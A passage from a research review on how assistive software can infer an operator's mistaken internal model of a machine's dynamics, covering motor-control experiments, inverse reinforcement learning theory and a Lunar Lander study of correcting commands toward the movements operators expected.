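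The fitted numbers may not describe a belief. Golub and colleagues tried several accounts of how the monkeys tracked the cursor, and most fitted about equally well. A version that ignored the cursor's earlier velocity still explained 54% and 46% of the error, measured slightly differently. Most of the result therefore comes from B̃, and a sceptic could say that B̃ is just a better translation of brain activity into intended direction than the experimenters' calibrated one. One reviewer asked much the same thing.

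Two results support interpreting the fitted model as the monkey's belief about the cursor. First, the fitted models showed that the monkeys meant to hold the cursor stiller before each movement, and move it faster during the movement, than it actually went, even though the fitting assumed nothing about speed. Second, when the experimenters changed the mapping for one monkey, the fitted model shifted towards the new mapping over the following trials, then back when they restored the old one, as a belief should with experience. Before the change, however, the mismatch between the fitted model and the actual mapping had stayed about the same throughout the session. Golub and colleagues suggest that the monkey made too few errors to have much reason to improve its model.

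The most direct test would be to use the fitted model as the real mapping and see whether the errors disappear. Golub and colleagues agreed with the reviewers that performance might improve, but left the experiment for later. *Constraints on neural redundancy*, a later study from the same group, used the method on three more monkeys that had learned a difficult second mapping. The monkeys' errors with the second mapping usually stayed above the level they had reached with the first, but were closer to that level when calculated using the fitted models. This supports the original finding, although a test by another group with a different method would be stronger evidence.

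### People steering with a joystick

The human experiment closest to the cart on a track is in *Influence of sensory modality and control dynamics on human path integration* (Stavropoulos, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2022). Participants sat on a moving platform, saw a target for one second on a virtual plain, and steered to where it had been. The joystick mostly controlled their speed on some trials and their acceleration on others. The setting drifted from trial to trial, and nobody told participants how close they had come to the target.

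For the same target, people travelled further when the stick behaved more like an acceleration control, as the cart's operator does. The correlation between the setting and the error in distance was 0.36 when people could see the ground moving, and 0.52 when they sat in the dark and could only feel the platform move. Squaring these gives the rough share of the variation in error associated with the setting, which is 13% with vision and 27% without. Both shares are well below 65%, but they leave out error from any mistaken belief that stayed the same across settings.

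Stavropoulos and colleagues explain the errors as a compromise between what people expected and what they sensed. The setting is a time constant, τ, which is larger when speed responds more slowly to the stick. In their model, a person's estimate is

log τ_estimated = w log τ_true + (1 − w) log τ_expected

where w is the weight on the evidence. Their fitted values imply that w was about 0.5 with vision and 0.08 in the dark. Suppose someone expects a time constant of 1.8 seconds and the true one is 3 seconds. With vision, they would settle on about 2.3 seconds. In the dark they would settle on 1.9, almost as if they had ignored the change.

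When Stavropoulos and colleagues recalculated each journey using the estimated τ, the errors no longer depended on the setting. But they had chosen the model's parameters to make those errors small, so their comparison with other models is more informative. A model in which people never updated their belief did as well in the dark but clearly worse with vision. Another, in which people reacted to what they sensed and had no belief about the dynamics, predicted a much stronger effect of the setting than the researchers observed. People seem to have had an internal model but to have updated it too little.

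### Drawing a path and catching a weight

Psychologists had found wrong beliefs about motion long before anyone tried to build an assistant that accounts for them. In 1981 Alfonso Caramazza, Michael McCloskey and Bert Green asked people to draw the path of a swinging pendulum's weight after someone cuts the string. If the string is cut at the bottom of the swing, the weight is moving sideways and falls in a curve. If it is cut at the very end of a swing, the weight is momentarily still and drops straight down. People made striking errors. Drawing on the same researchers' work, The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics* reported that many students who had taken physics still seemed to think of motion as a push that gradually runs out. The cart's operator makes a similar mistake in expecting the cart to stop when the push stops.

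But people do much better when they have to act. According to *Tangled Physics*, later research found that people who moved a cup to catch the weight from an animated pendulum were far more accurate than people who drew its path. *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* argues that people have several systems of physical knowledge, some better than others, and use whichever suits the task. However, *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience*, a review, concludes that people can make basic mistakes even in realistic and familiar situations.

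These findings are weak evidence about operators. Someone who draws the wrong path may still steer well, so a physics questionnaire could easily be a poor test of an operator. And someone who catches a falling weight has practiced with falling objects all their life, which doesn't prepare them for an unfamiliar joystick.

### When the aircraft changes under the pilot

Aviation has a long record of pilots making things worse by trying to correct them. A US military standard, quoted in the Flight Science & Technology Research Group's *Aircraft Pilot Couplings*, defines pilot-induced oscillation as a lasting or uncontrollable swing caused by the pilot's own attempts at control. Delay is one cause. Suppose an aircraft's nose rises and falls every two seconds and a correction takes one second to take effect. A push meant to lower the nose will then act when the nose is already low and drive it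 lower, so the pilot pulls back, again too late.

Delay can cause dangerous oscillations even if the pilot understands the aircraft perfectly. The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) describes how they arise when a pilot has to make quick, forceful corrections in an aircraft with too much lag. A better internal model might help the pilot correct earlier or more gently, but the task may not allow that.

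Other oscillations involve a wrong model more directly. The surfaces that steer an aircraft can move only so fast. Within that limit, the aircraft responds as the pilot has learned to expect. Beyond it, the surfaces fall behind the stick and the response can change abruptly. In one landing test, the Space Shuttle oscillated near touchdown when the pilot's commands were large enough to exceed such a limit. In older hydraulic controls, the stick resisted further movement at the limit. Electronic controls, as the National Research Council points out, give no direct sign of it, so a pilot's internal model can become wrong without warning.

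Software that shares the controls can have the same effect. Systems that steady an aircraft often move the same control surfaces as the pilot, which can leave the pilot with much less control than usual. An assistant can therefore cause errors in an operator's model as well as correct for them.

A National Research Council committee believed that in most of the severe events blamed on pilot error, the aircraft's behaviour had misled the pilot. Analysts could often work out afterwards what the pilot should have done, but the committee thought pilots could seldom find and carry out those actions in time. This is expert judgement and gives no percentage, but it is a good reason not to treat every wrong internal model as the operator's fault.

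### Telling the explanations apart

Random noise is the easiest alternative explanation to test, because it scatters errors. *The dynamics of motor learning through the formation of internal models*, a study of people learning to move a cursor with their bodies, leaves noise out and assumes that errors come from a predictable process. But a consistent error doesn't prove a wrong belief, since an operator who is unsure how far the machine has gone may stop early every time to be safe. Changing the dynamics helps to tell the two apart, by showing whether the errors change as the supposed belief predicts. They did in Stavropoulos and colleagues' experiment, where people went further as the control became more sluggish, whereas growing uncertainty would have made them stop short.

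Slow reactions are harder to separate from a wrong belief, because both can make an operator brake too late. Reddy and colleagues' Lunar Lander players seemed to underestimate gravity, but part of their difficulty may have been that the game was too fast for them. Researchers can separate the two by looking at what operators do before they have had time to react. Van Helvert, Selen and colleagues (2025), in *Internal models in active self-motion estimation*, had people steer a sled in the dark to a remembered target 30 cm away, and varied how fast the sled moved for a given turn of the wheel. When the changes were unpredictable, people steered in their usual way for about 300 milliseconds and only then adjusted. When each setting resembled the one before, they steered differently from the start. That early difference must have come from what they expected, because they had not yet had time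 to respond to the sled.

The same experiment shows that feedback can reduce the error caused by a wrong expectation. When van Helvert and colleagues suddenly made the wheel 40% more sensitive, a person who didn't adjust would have overshot by 12 cm. On average, participants overshot by less than that on the first attempt, and by even less on later ones. So a wrong expectation probably does most harm when feedback is late or poor, as is common in teleoperation. Contrary to the theory, people who had just had a long run with a constant setting were not the slowest to adjust.

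An operator might know the true dynamics but find them too complicated to plan with in the time available, and so steer by a simpler version. Reddy and colleagues raise this alternative explanation themselves, and it is the hardest to rule out. The operator's commands would look just like those of someone who believed the simpler version. Neither Golub and colleagues' method nor Stavropoulos and colleagues' model could distinguish the two, because both infer what the operator believes from the commands.

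A prediction test might distinguish an operator with a false belief about the dynamics from one who knows them but plans with a simplified model. Each operator would watch a moving cart with the stick centred and mark where it will be in two seconds. The first would put the mark too close, while the second would get it right but still overshoot when driving. The pendulum studies suggest that the test should be as much like real control as possible, for instance by asking the operator to move a marker to meet the cart. Slowing the cart down would be another check, since extra time should help the second operator more than the first. The result would matter when choosing between assistance and teaching, because producing the expected movement could help both operators, but explaining how the stick works would tell the second one nothing new.

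## How can a machine infer what the operator believes about the system?

A prediction test takes the operator away from the controls, so an assistant in service has to infer the operator's internal model from their commands. Software can learn a machine's real dynamics by fitting a rule to recorded examples of a state, a command and the state that followed. It can't learn an internal model this way, because the examples would need to include the state the operator expected to follow, which no sensor records. When the cart's operator centres the stick, expecting the cart to stop immediately, the log shows only that it rolled on.

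In their paper on beliefs, Reddy and colleagues infer the operator's internal model of the system with an algorithm called inverse soft Q-learning. The algorithm assumes that the operator's commands would work well if that model were correct, and it searches for the model that best explains the observed commands.

### From commands to beliefs

The algorithm needs a rule for how people choose commands. Let Q(s, a) be, roughly, the total future reward that the operator expects after giving command a in state s. The probability of each command is then

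π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(Q(s, a′))

This is called a softmax rule, and it has the same form as Javdani and colleagues' model of how people give commands, with reward in place of cost. The operator's belief enters through the soft Bellman equation, which says where Q comes from:

Q(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a))

Here R is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and V is the value of a state. The equation is "soft" because V is a smoothed version of the value of the best command. Most methods use the machine's real dynamics for T, but inverse soft Q-learning treats T as the operator's unknown internal model.

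Suppose the cart reaches the mark while still moving, and the operator can either centre the stick or pull it back. For an operator who knows that centring leaves the cart rolling, centring might be worth −4 and pulling back −2. The softmax rule then gives centring a probability of 0.12. For an operator who believes that centring stops the cart and pulling back drives it away in reverse, centring might be worth 0 and pulling back −2, which raises the probability to 0.88. Centring the stick is therefore about seven times as likely under the wrong model as under the right one, and doing so on three separate approaches is about 400 times as likely.

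The algorithm makes this comparison over all the recorded commands at once, by minimising

Σ −log π(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ(s, a)²

The first sum runs over the observed commands and is small when the fitted Q makes them likely. In the second, δ is the difference between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation, and ρ sets the weight of a violation. Without the second sum, the algorithm could give centring a high value and learn nothing about beliefs. In the example, the real dynamics make centring worth −4. Setting that value to 0 would fit the commands better but leave δ = 4, which adds a penalty of 16 if ρ is 2. Switching to the wrong internal model fits the commands equally well and adds no penalty.

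The training tasks use known rewards because Q depends on the reward as well as the internal model. An operator who lets the cart roll past a mark may want to stop at the mark and wrongly expect the cart to stop there, or may want to go further and know that it will roll. If the experimenter has told the operator to park at the mark, only the first explanation remains. Reddy and colleagues say that the algorithm can in principle work without known rewards, but that finding the correct internal model is then usually too difficult.

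### Why one task is not enough

Even when the reward is known, many different internal models can explain an operator's commands on a single task. For example, if the operator believes that every command takes the cart straight to the mark, no command is a mistake, so this model is compatible with anything the operator does. A model in which only the commands the operator used lead to the mark fits even better, but we can't learn from either model how the operator thinks the stick works.

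The first remedy is to record the operator on many tasks and require one internal model to explain their actions on all of them. For example, an operator might centre the stick on reaching a mark at 5 metres in one task and a mark at 10 metres in another. A belief that centring stops the cart explains both actions, while a belief that centring takes the cart to the 5-metre mark explains only the first.

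The second remedy, which Reddy and colleagues call the action intent prior, assumes that the operator expects something the machine can really do:

T(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b T_real(s′ | s, b) f(b | s, a)

Here a is the command the operator gives, b is the command they would have given if they had known the real dynamics, and f is the probability of b given a. The algorithm now fits f instead of T directly. If someone presses "left" and means "down", f links the two buttons, and the movement they expect is whatever "down" really does.

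This prior suits an operator who has mixed up the controls better than one who ignores inertia. An operator who ignores inertia believes that a cart moving at 2 metres per second can stop instantly. The prior rules out that belief because no command can stop the cart that fast, and the closest available is full braking.

### Two simulated users with false beliefs

In a simulation, researchers choose the false belief, so they can check whether the algorithm recovers it. Reddy and colleagues began with a 7 by 7 grid where any square could be the target and four buttons moved the user one square up, down, left or right. One simulated user confused the buttons in the same way on every square. Another confused them differently from square to square, so it might take "left" to mean "down" on one square and "right" on another. Both users chose well given what they believed. The algorithm saw 1,000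 attempts at each training task.

The estimated internal models became more accurate with more training tasks. The consistent mix-up was much easier to learn than the varying one. The action intent prior helped in learning the consistent mix-up, but its effect on learning the varying one was inconsistent.

The second simulation is close to the cart on a track. The user had to move a point mass to a target inside a square, using arrow keys that set its acceleration. In each direction, the motion followed

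new position = position + a × velocity + b × key

new velocity = c × velocity + d × key

In the real dynamics, b is 0 and the other three numbers are 1, so a key press changes the velocity and the mass keeps moving afterwards. The user believed that the mass had no inertia and that a key press moved it directly, so b = 1 and c = d = 0. Without help, the user swung back and forth around the target or left the square. The algorithm recovered the user's values of b, c and d. When the software then replaced each command with the one that best produced the movement the user expected, the user tended to go straight to the target.

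This is good evidence that the mathematics works when its assumptions hold. But the point-mass user behaved exactly as the algorithm assumes people do, and supplied 49,000 attempts, 1,000 at each of 49 tasks. In the later Lunar Lander study, each human player flew 45 unassisted attempts.

### What the method takes for granted

Reddy and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is the size of the internal model. By their count, it had at most seven parameters in continuous tasks, although the point-mass equations have eight. For Lunar Lander, the algorithm considered only 100 random settings of seven physics parameters. They write that larger models would need a better way to exclude false fits than using many tasks and the action intent prior. This matters for teleoperation because a model of a robot arm with several joints, friction and a changing load could easily need more than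 seven parameters.

The method also assumes that the operator's belief stays fixed. Reddy and colleagues consider this reasonable for someone who has practised with a system and still finds it unintuitive, but a beginner may be wrong in a different way after every attempt. Even Golub and colleagues' skilled monkey changed its apparent internal model when the experimenters changed the cursor.

A third assumption is that someone already knows the real dynamics or has learned them separately. Both the action intent prior and any correction based on the result depend on them. If the assistant has the dynamics wrong, an operator who has them right will look mistaken. One method in Backman and colleagues' comparison had this kind of error because it left out the drone's inertia.

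One reviewer of Reddy and colleagues' paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, also asked how to get a person to pursue a specified reward outside a game. This is a serious problem because telling an operator to park at a mark sets the goal but not how much they care about speed, effort or safety. If a cautious operator always brakes early and the assumed reward leaves out caution, the algorithm may infer that the operator expects the brakes to be weak.

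The same reviewer was puzzled by the grid, because a user who watched the result of each button press would soon notice that the buttons were mixed up. Their mistakes might then come from having too little time to choose. The reviewer also called the penalty for violating the Bellman equation inefficient and unstable. They objected that the continuous version assumes each command has one certain outcome, although people seem to allow for uncertainty.

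Another reviewer questioned the assumption that an operator plans almost perfectly but may hold a completely wrong belief, and wanted a more principled way to allow for both false beliefs and poor planning. I think this is the most important objection for an assistant in actual use, because a real operator is likely to have some false beliefs and also plan imperfectly. The softmax rule allows for random slips but not for a consistent planning error, which the algorithm can only treat as a false belief.

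### Telling a false belief from an unusual preference

A third reviewer argued that the algorithm should learn the reward and the internal model together. Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, and it usually assumes that the person knows the real dynamics. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set out a broader problem with three unknowns: the reward, the dynamics the person believes in, and the real dynamics. Their method looks for the values that maximise

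Σ [log π(a | s) + log T_real(s′ | s, a)]

The first term measures how well the reward and the believed dynamics explain the person's choices, and the second measures how well the estimated real dynamics explain what happened next.

Herman and colleagues tested this on a simulated traveller crossing a map made from a satellite image. Each step went in the intended direction 80% of the time on open ground and 30% in forest. Joint estimation needed fewer demonstrations than two earlier methods, because the traveller's choice of route gives information about terrain the traveller never entered. But the simulated traveller knew the real dynamics, and the method used one set of numbers for both belief and reality. The experiment therefore didn't test whether the method can discover a false belief.

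Reddy and colleagues ran that test on their grid, with a user who mixed up the buttons in the same way everywhere. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the user knew the buttons, failed to recover the reward. A variant of Herman and colleagues' method, which estimated the reward and the false belief together, did better than chance but much worse than a two-stage approach. The two-stage approach first learned the belief from tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer the unknown reward.

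Estimating an operator's reward and beliefs jointly is difficult because different combinations of the two can explain the same behaviour. A driver who takes a bend very fast, for example, may enjoy the risk or may overestimate the tyres' grip. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how an unconstrained algorithm raises the reward for what the person did and also shifts the believed dynamics so that those actions lead to better states. The algorithm then can't distinguish a high reward from false optimism about the dynamics.

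### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that more data alone would not solve this problem. They model a person as a reward R and a planner p, which is everything that turns the reward into behaviour, including biases and false beliefs. A pair (p, R) explains the behaviour π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and produces π.

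The theorem allows some absurd explanations of the cart operator's behavior. The operator may want nothing and simply move the stick this way. They may want to make exactly these stick movements in exactly these situations, and do so perfectly. Or they may hate making these movements but always do what they hate most. All three predict the operator's commands as well as the sensible explanation does. Watching for longer can't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

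Scientists often prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, and the absurd ones contain hardly anything else, so they are close to the shortest possible. A sensible explanation must also specify how strong each bias is, which probably makes it longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this step rather than prove it. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner adds almost no length, so choosing the simpler explanation doesn't reliably distinguish what a person wants from the opposite.

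In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the last two tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice stays in the game. She may want the money and believe, from the odds, that Bob's hand is weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he has the tens. Her decision is sensible under either pair of reward and belief, even though the two rewards are opposites.

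In practice, we could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, but point out that we would still be making assumptions about how people pursue what they want. They call these normative assumptions, and observation alone can't supply them. Inverse soft Q-learning makes two strong normative assumptions: that the operator plans almost perfectly under the internal model, and that the rewards of the training tasks are known. Using many tasks helps because of these assumptions. Without them, more tasks would give the algorithm more behaviour to explain and no way to choose between explanations.

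### Learning how people go wrong

An assistant could make weaker assumptions and learn the planner from data, including any biases. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with a neural network that takes a map and a reward and produces a plan. They assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks. The theorem still applies under that assumption alone, because someone who perfectly pursues a reward behaves just like someone who perfectly avoids its opposite. So they also assumed either that the rewards of some tasks are known, as in inverse soft Q-learning, or that the person is close to optimal. In the second case, they trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted it to the person.

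They tested both versions on 12 simulated people in 14-by-14 grids, where each step could slip sideways. Some of these people had wrong beliefs about the dynamics. The overconfident ones overestimated the chance that a step would go as planned, and the underconfident ones underestimated it. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would collect by acting on the inferred reward.

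| Simulated person | Assume perfect planning | Assume random errors | Learn from known rewards | Learn, assuming near-optimal planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% |
| Overconfident, with random errors | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% |
| Underconfident | 88.0% | 74.7% | 86.7% | 88.5% |
| Underconfident, with random errors | 86.7% | 91.3% | 91.2% | 92.4% |
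| Average of all 12 | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one. The near-optimal version needed to start from a perfect planner, and scored only 2.6% without it. But the neural network was an imprecise planner, which lowered scores more than learning the biases raised them. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner that did not account for false beliefs, the scores for the overconfident and underconfident people who made no random errors rose to 97.5% and 98.9%.

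So these false beliefs did little harm, and failing to allow for random errors could do far more. This result may not carry over to the cart. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming perfect planning works on these maps as long as the person eventually reaches the best square, because the software can then identify the destination. The cart's operator overshoots the mark, so the cart's final position is misleading evidence of the goal.

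Irrational behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour if the observer knows the kind of irrationality. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a hole, with two rewards of different sizes beyond it. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which they prefer. An optimist reveals their preference by taking the risk and heading for the larger reward. An operator's false belief could similarly help an assistant infer what the operator wants, but only if the assistant has identified the belief correctly.

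### When the estimate of the belief is slightly wrong

No estimate of an operator's internal model will be exact, so it matters how much a small error can distort the inferred goal. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that none of the standard models of behaviour can guarantee a reward with the right optimal behaviour if the assumed dynamics are wrong at all. They presumed that nearly correct dynamics would still give a nearly correct reward. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that however small the error in the dynamics, the inferred reward can be almost unrelated to the true one.

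A small error in an operator's beliefs can lead an assistant to misjudge what the operator wants. Suppose a command leads to one of two outcomes, worth +1,000 and −1,000 to the operator. An operator who believes the odds are even expects to gain nothing, and so is indifferent to the command. The real odds are 51 to 49 in favour of the good outcome, which makes the command worth 0.51 × 1,000 − 0.49 × 1,000 = 20. An assistant that assumes the operator knows the real odds may conclude from this indifference that neither outcome matters to the operator, even though the operator's estimate is off by only one percentage point.

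Examples like this need large rewards that almost exactly cancel out. Skalse and Abate note that their negative results may not hold if the assistant can restrict the possible rewards in advance. Many shared-autonomy systems do this by listing a few objects that the operator might want to reach. A short list may well protect against a small error about the dynamics. But in the earlier cart example, where the operator's error was large, the assistant had only two targets to choose from and still became 90% sure of the wrong one.

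Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They too constructed cases where a tiny error in the model of the person ruins the inferred reward, but considered them unlikely in practice because the person has to deviate at exactly the recorded actions. Under an extra condition, they proved that

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

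where D measures how far the person's real choices diverge from the assistant's predictions, averaged over the situations the person encounters, and c is a positive constant. The condition, strong log-concavity, roughly means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. In grid worlds and Lunar Lander, with both simulated biases and human data, small errors in the model of the person did not lead to large errors in the reward.

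The two results are compatible, since one concerns the worst case and the other adds a condition that excludes it. Skalse and Abate object that the condition is hard to interpret and that Hong and colleagues don't show when to expect it to hold. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem that violates it. Skalse and Abate also criticise measuring error by the numerical distance between rewards, because two close rewards can lead to opposite behaviour.

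Where the condition holds, there is reason to estimate the operator's belief, even roughly. Suppose an assistant predicts that an operator who wants the near target will brake with probability 0.9, but the operator never brakes. The divergence at that moment is −log 0.1, or about 2.3. If a fitted internal model instead predicts with probability 0.9 that the operator won't brake, the divergence falls to −log 0.9, or about 0.1. An improvement of that size in every situation would make the bound on the reward error about 22 times smaller.

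## Does it help to carry out the movement the operator expected?

It helped in the one experiment that tested this on people by inferring their internal models of the system. Twelve people landed a simulated spacecraft significantly more often when software replaced their commands with ones that produced roughly the movements they seemed to expect. The reason is less certain, because the software also slowed the craft, which makes landing easier for anyone.

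Reddy and colleagues introduced the method in their paper on beliefs and called it internal-to-real dynamics transfer, or dynamics transfer for short. They compare it to training a robot in simulation and then adapting what it learned to the real world. The operator's idea of how the machine works corresponds to the simulation. The assistant takes commands that would succeed if that idea were correct and translates them into commands that succeed on the real machine.

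### Matching the expected state

The assistant begins with its estimate of the operator's internal model, T. When the operator gives a command, the assistant uses T to predict the next state the operator expects. It then carries out whichever command has a real result most like that prediction:

a = argmin_b D_KL( T(s′ | s, a_h) ‖ T_real(s′ | s, b) )

Here a_h is the operator's command, b stands for each command the machine could carry out, and a is the one it does carry out. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how poorly one probability distribution, Q, matches another, P:

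D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(s′) log [P(s′) / Q(s′)]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as Q gives less probability to outcomes that P makes likely. Suppose an operator is certain that the cart will stop. One command stops it 80% of the time and another stops it 90% of the time. The divergence is −log 0.8 (about 0.22) for the first command and −log 0.9 (about 0.11) for the second, so the assistant picks the second.

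It would pick that command even if the remaining 10% of cases ended in a collision and the first command's remaining 20% ended in a harmless roll of a few centimetres. The formula measures only how well the result matches the expectation, not how good or bad the other results are. A designer who cares about collisions has to add a separate safety check.

Because the assistant doesn't judge whether results are good or bad, it can work without a reward or a list of goals once it has an estimate of the operator's internal model. If the operator wants to stop halfway along the track, the assistant carries out the stop without having to work out why. If the operator's internal model is correct and the assistant knows this, the operator's command already has a divergence of zero, so the assistant doesn't change it.

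Taken literally, the formula breaks down when the dynamics are deterministic, meaning that each command has one certain result. Each distribution then puts all its probability on a single state. The divergence is zero if the expected state and the real one are identical, and infinite if they differ at all, so it can't rank two commands that both miss. The practical reading is to choose the command whose real result is nearest to the expected state. This follows from the formula if we add a little random noise of the same size to both predictions. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in every direction, the divergence is

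D_KL = (distance between the two states)² / 2σ²

so the nearest state also has the lowest divergence.

### Stopping the cart

Suppose the cart is rolling at 0.5 m/s, the assistant chooses a new command once a second, and the operator centres the stick, expecting the cart to stop. An assistant that obeys the stick applies no acceleration, so a second later the cart is still moving at 0.5 m/s. An assistant using dynamics transfer chooses the command that brings the speed to zero, so it brakes at 0.5 m/s², half the cart's maximum, and the cart is at rest after one second.

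At 2 m/s, the assistant cannot bring the cart to the expected state, because even full braking leaves it moving at 1 m/s after one second. No other command gets closer, so the assistant brakes fully, and does so again in the next second if the operator leaves the stick centred. The cart then stops 2 metres beyond the point where the operator let go.

These figures compare only speeds, but the state also includes position. The operator whose cart was moving at 0.5 m/s expected it to stop where it was, but it rolled another 25 centimetres while braking. The assistant could match the expected position alone only by braking fully for the whole second, which would bring the cart back to where it started but leave it moving backwards at 0.5 m/s. If an error of one metre counts the same as an error of one metre per second, the best compromise is to brake at 0.6 m/s², which leaves the cart rolling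 backwards at 0.1 m/s. The operator's internal model doesn't determine how much each part of the state matters, so the designer has to decide.

The time between commands also matters. If the assistant chooses a command ten times a second, full braking slows the cart by only 0.1 m/s per step, so the assistant can't stop it in one step even from 0.5 m/s. The assistant then brakes at full strength almost the whole time and stops the cart in half a second. This is closer to what the operator expected, but much rougher on anything the cart is carrying.

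With such short steps, a cart moving at speed v rolls on for about v²/2 metres after the operator centres the stick, which is 0.125 metres at 0.5 m/s, 0.5 metres at 1 m/s and 2 metres at 2 m/s. Dynamics transfer therefore works well when the machine can nearly do what the operator expects, and gets worse quickly as the expectation becomes less realistic. The assistant also waits for the operator to let go before it brakes, while one that had correctly guessed the mark could brake earlier.

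For this operator, the assistant has in effect turned a stick that sets acceleration into one that sets speed, within the limits of the brakes. Engineers often build this conversion in for every operator, as in the drone that Backman and colleagues tested. Stability control in cars similarly tries to make a skidding car turn the way the driver's steering would normally turn it. Dynamics transfer instead uses the operator's behaviour to estimate the response the operator expects. If the estimate is wrong, the assistant introduces new errors. For example, if an operator who understands the cart centres the stick to let it coast, the cart would brake for no apparent reason.

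### Twelve players and a lunar lander

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on nine men and three women, with an average age of 24, who played Lunar Lander, the game of landing between two flags. The flags could be in any of nine places, and the players had six commands that combined the main engine with the side thrusters. Each player learned the rules, practised for 9 to 18 attempts, and then made 45 attempts with assistance and 45 without. The researchers varied which condition came first so that improvement with practice wouldn't favour either one.

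Without help, the players often hit the ground, as though they underestimated gravity. The algorithm could vary seven physical parameters to explain their commands. Game speed, which sets how much time passes in the physics at each step, mattered far more than the others. The players' commands best fit a game that ran more slowly than the real one, with weaker forces and slower motion.

During assisted attempts, the software predicted what each of the player's commands would have done in the slower game, then carried out whichever command would come closest to that result in the real game. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less often with this assistance (p < 0.0001 for both). Judging from the test statistics, the average improvement in each rate was about three times the standard deviation of the improvements across players, so nearly all players probably benefited.

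The craft's average speed fell by 30%, and it tipped over less often. The rate of switching between commands rose from 18 a minute to 84. Reddy and colleagues credit the faster switching with helping players keep the craft steady. But the increase isn't unique to dynamics transfer. According to a figure caption in *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (Reddy, 2022), people flying this game with the reinforcement-learning copilot also switched commands faster than people flying alone. If the counts are of commands the craft carried out, some of the increase may also come from the software's own switching.

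Players rated statements about each condition from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). These are some of the average ratings from Reddy and colleagues' questionnaire:

| Statement | Alone | Assisted | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 | Not significant |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 | p < 0.01 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 | p < 0.01 |
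| I improved over time | 3.08 | 5.83 | p < 0.0001 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 | p < 0.001 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 | p < 0.001 |

The first two rows are what we would hope to see if the method works. Although the software was overriding players' commands, they didn't report that it carried out their actions any less, and they reported that it carried out their intended actions much more. Players seem to have distinguished between an action and an intended action, since the two ratings were about two points apart without assistance.

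The wording is a little ambiguous, though. The unassisted game carried out every command exactly, so a player who took "my actions were carried out" literally should have answered 7. The average was 4.83, which suggests that many players were also thinking about what their commands achieved. And with only 12 players, the lack of a significant change in that rating doesn't show that it stayed the same.

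The game remained hard even with assistance, as the last two rows show. On average, players neither agreed nor disagreed that they had landed between the flags, and they still tended to disagree that they had avoided crashing.

### A false belief, slow reactions or a steadier craft

Nobody can check the inferred internal model directly, because nobody knows what the players believed. Reddy and colleagues argue that because the model helped players, we can have some confidence that it was accurate. This argument is partly convincing, since replacing people's commands according to a badly wrong model could easily have made the craft harder to fly. But an inaccurate model might also have helped if it happened to slow and steady the craft.

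The way Reddy and colleagues fitted the model makes this more of a concern. Some players had to begin with assistance, before they had made any unassisted attempts that a model could be fitted to. The researchers therefore assisted each player with a model fitted to the unassisted attempts of all the earlier players. Afterwards, they fitted a model to that player's own unassisted attempts and checked that it came out the same. The experiment is thus evidence that one model helped a group of similar people, but weak evidence that an assistant can detect one person's particular misunderstanding. The players may all have shared the same false belief, or the algorithm, which chose among only 100 settings of the physics, may have settled on one that would make the game easier for anybody.

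Slow reactions could also have produced the inferred model. A lower game speed is roughly slow motion, in which late commands would look well timed, so the algorithm would attribute the lateness to a belief that the game was slower. The assistance could still help a slow player by giving them more time, but it wouldn't be correcting a false belief.

A third possibility is that players misjudged the state of the craft. In a later experiment with 12 people, described in Reddy's dissertation, players kept the lander more level when software exaggerated its tilt on the display. Reddy suggests that people may tend to underestimate the tilt. If so, some of the errors that the 2018 algorithm attributed to beliefs about the physics may have come from misreading the screen.

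To tell whether slowing the craft could account for the whole improvement, we need to know how well players do with assistance that steadies it without modeling their beliefs. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes such a copilot for the same game. At each step, the copilot simulated 10 random sequences of commands and measured how widely the craft's final positions varied. Part of its reward was for keeping the craft where this variation was large, because the player can control a craft that can still go to many different places. The rest was for landing at the right site, which the copilot couldn't see.

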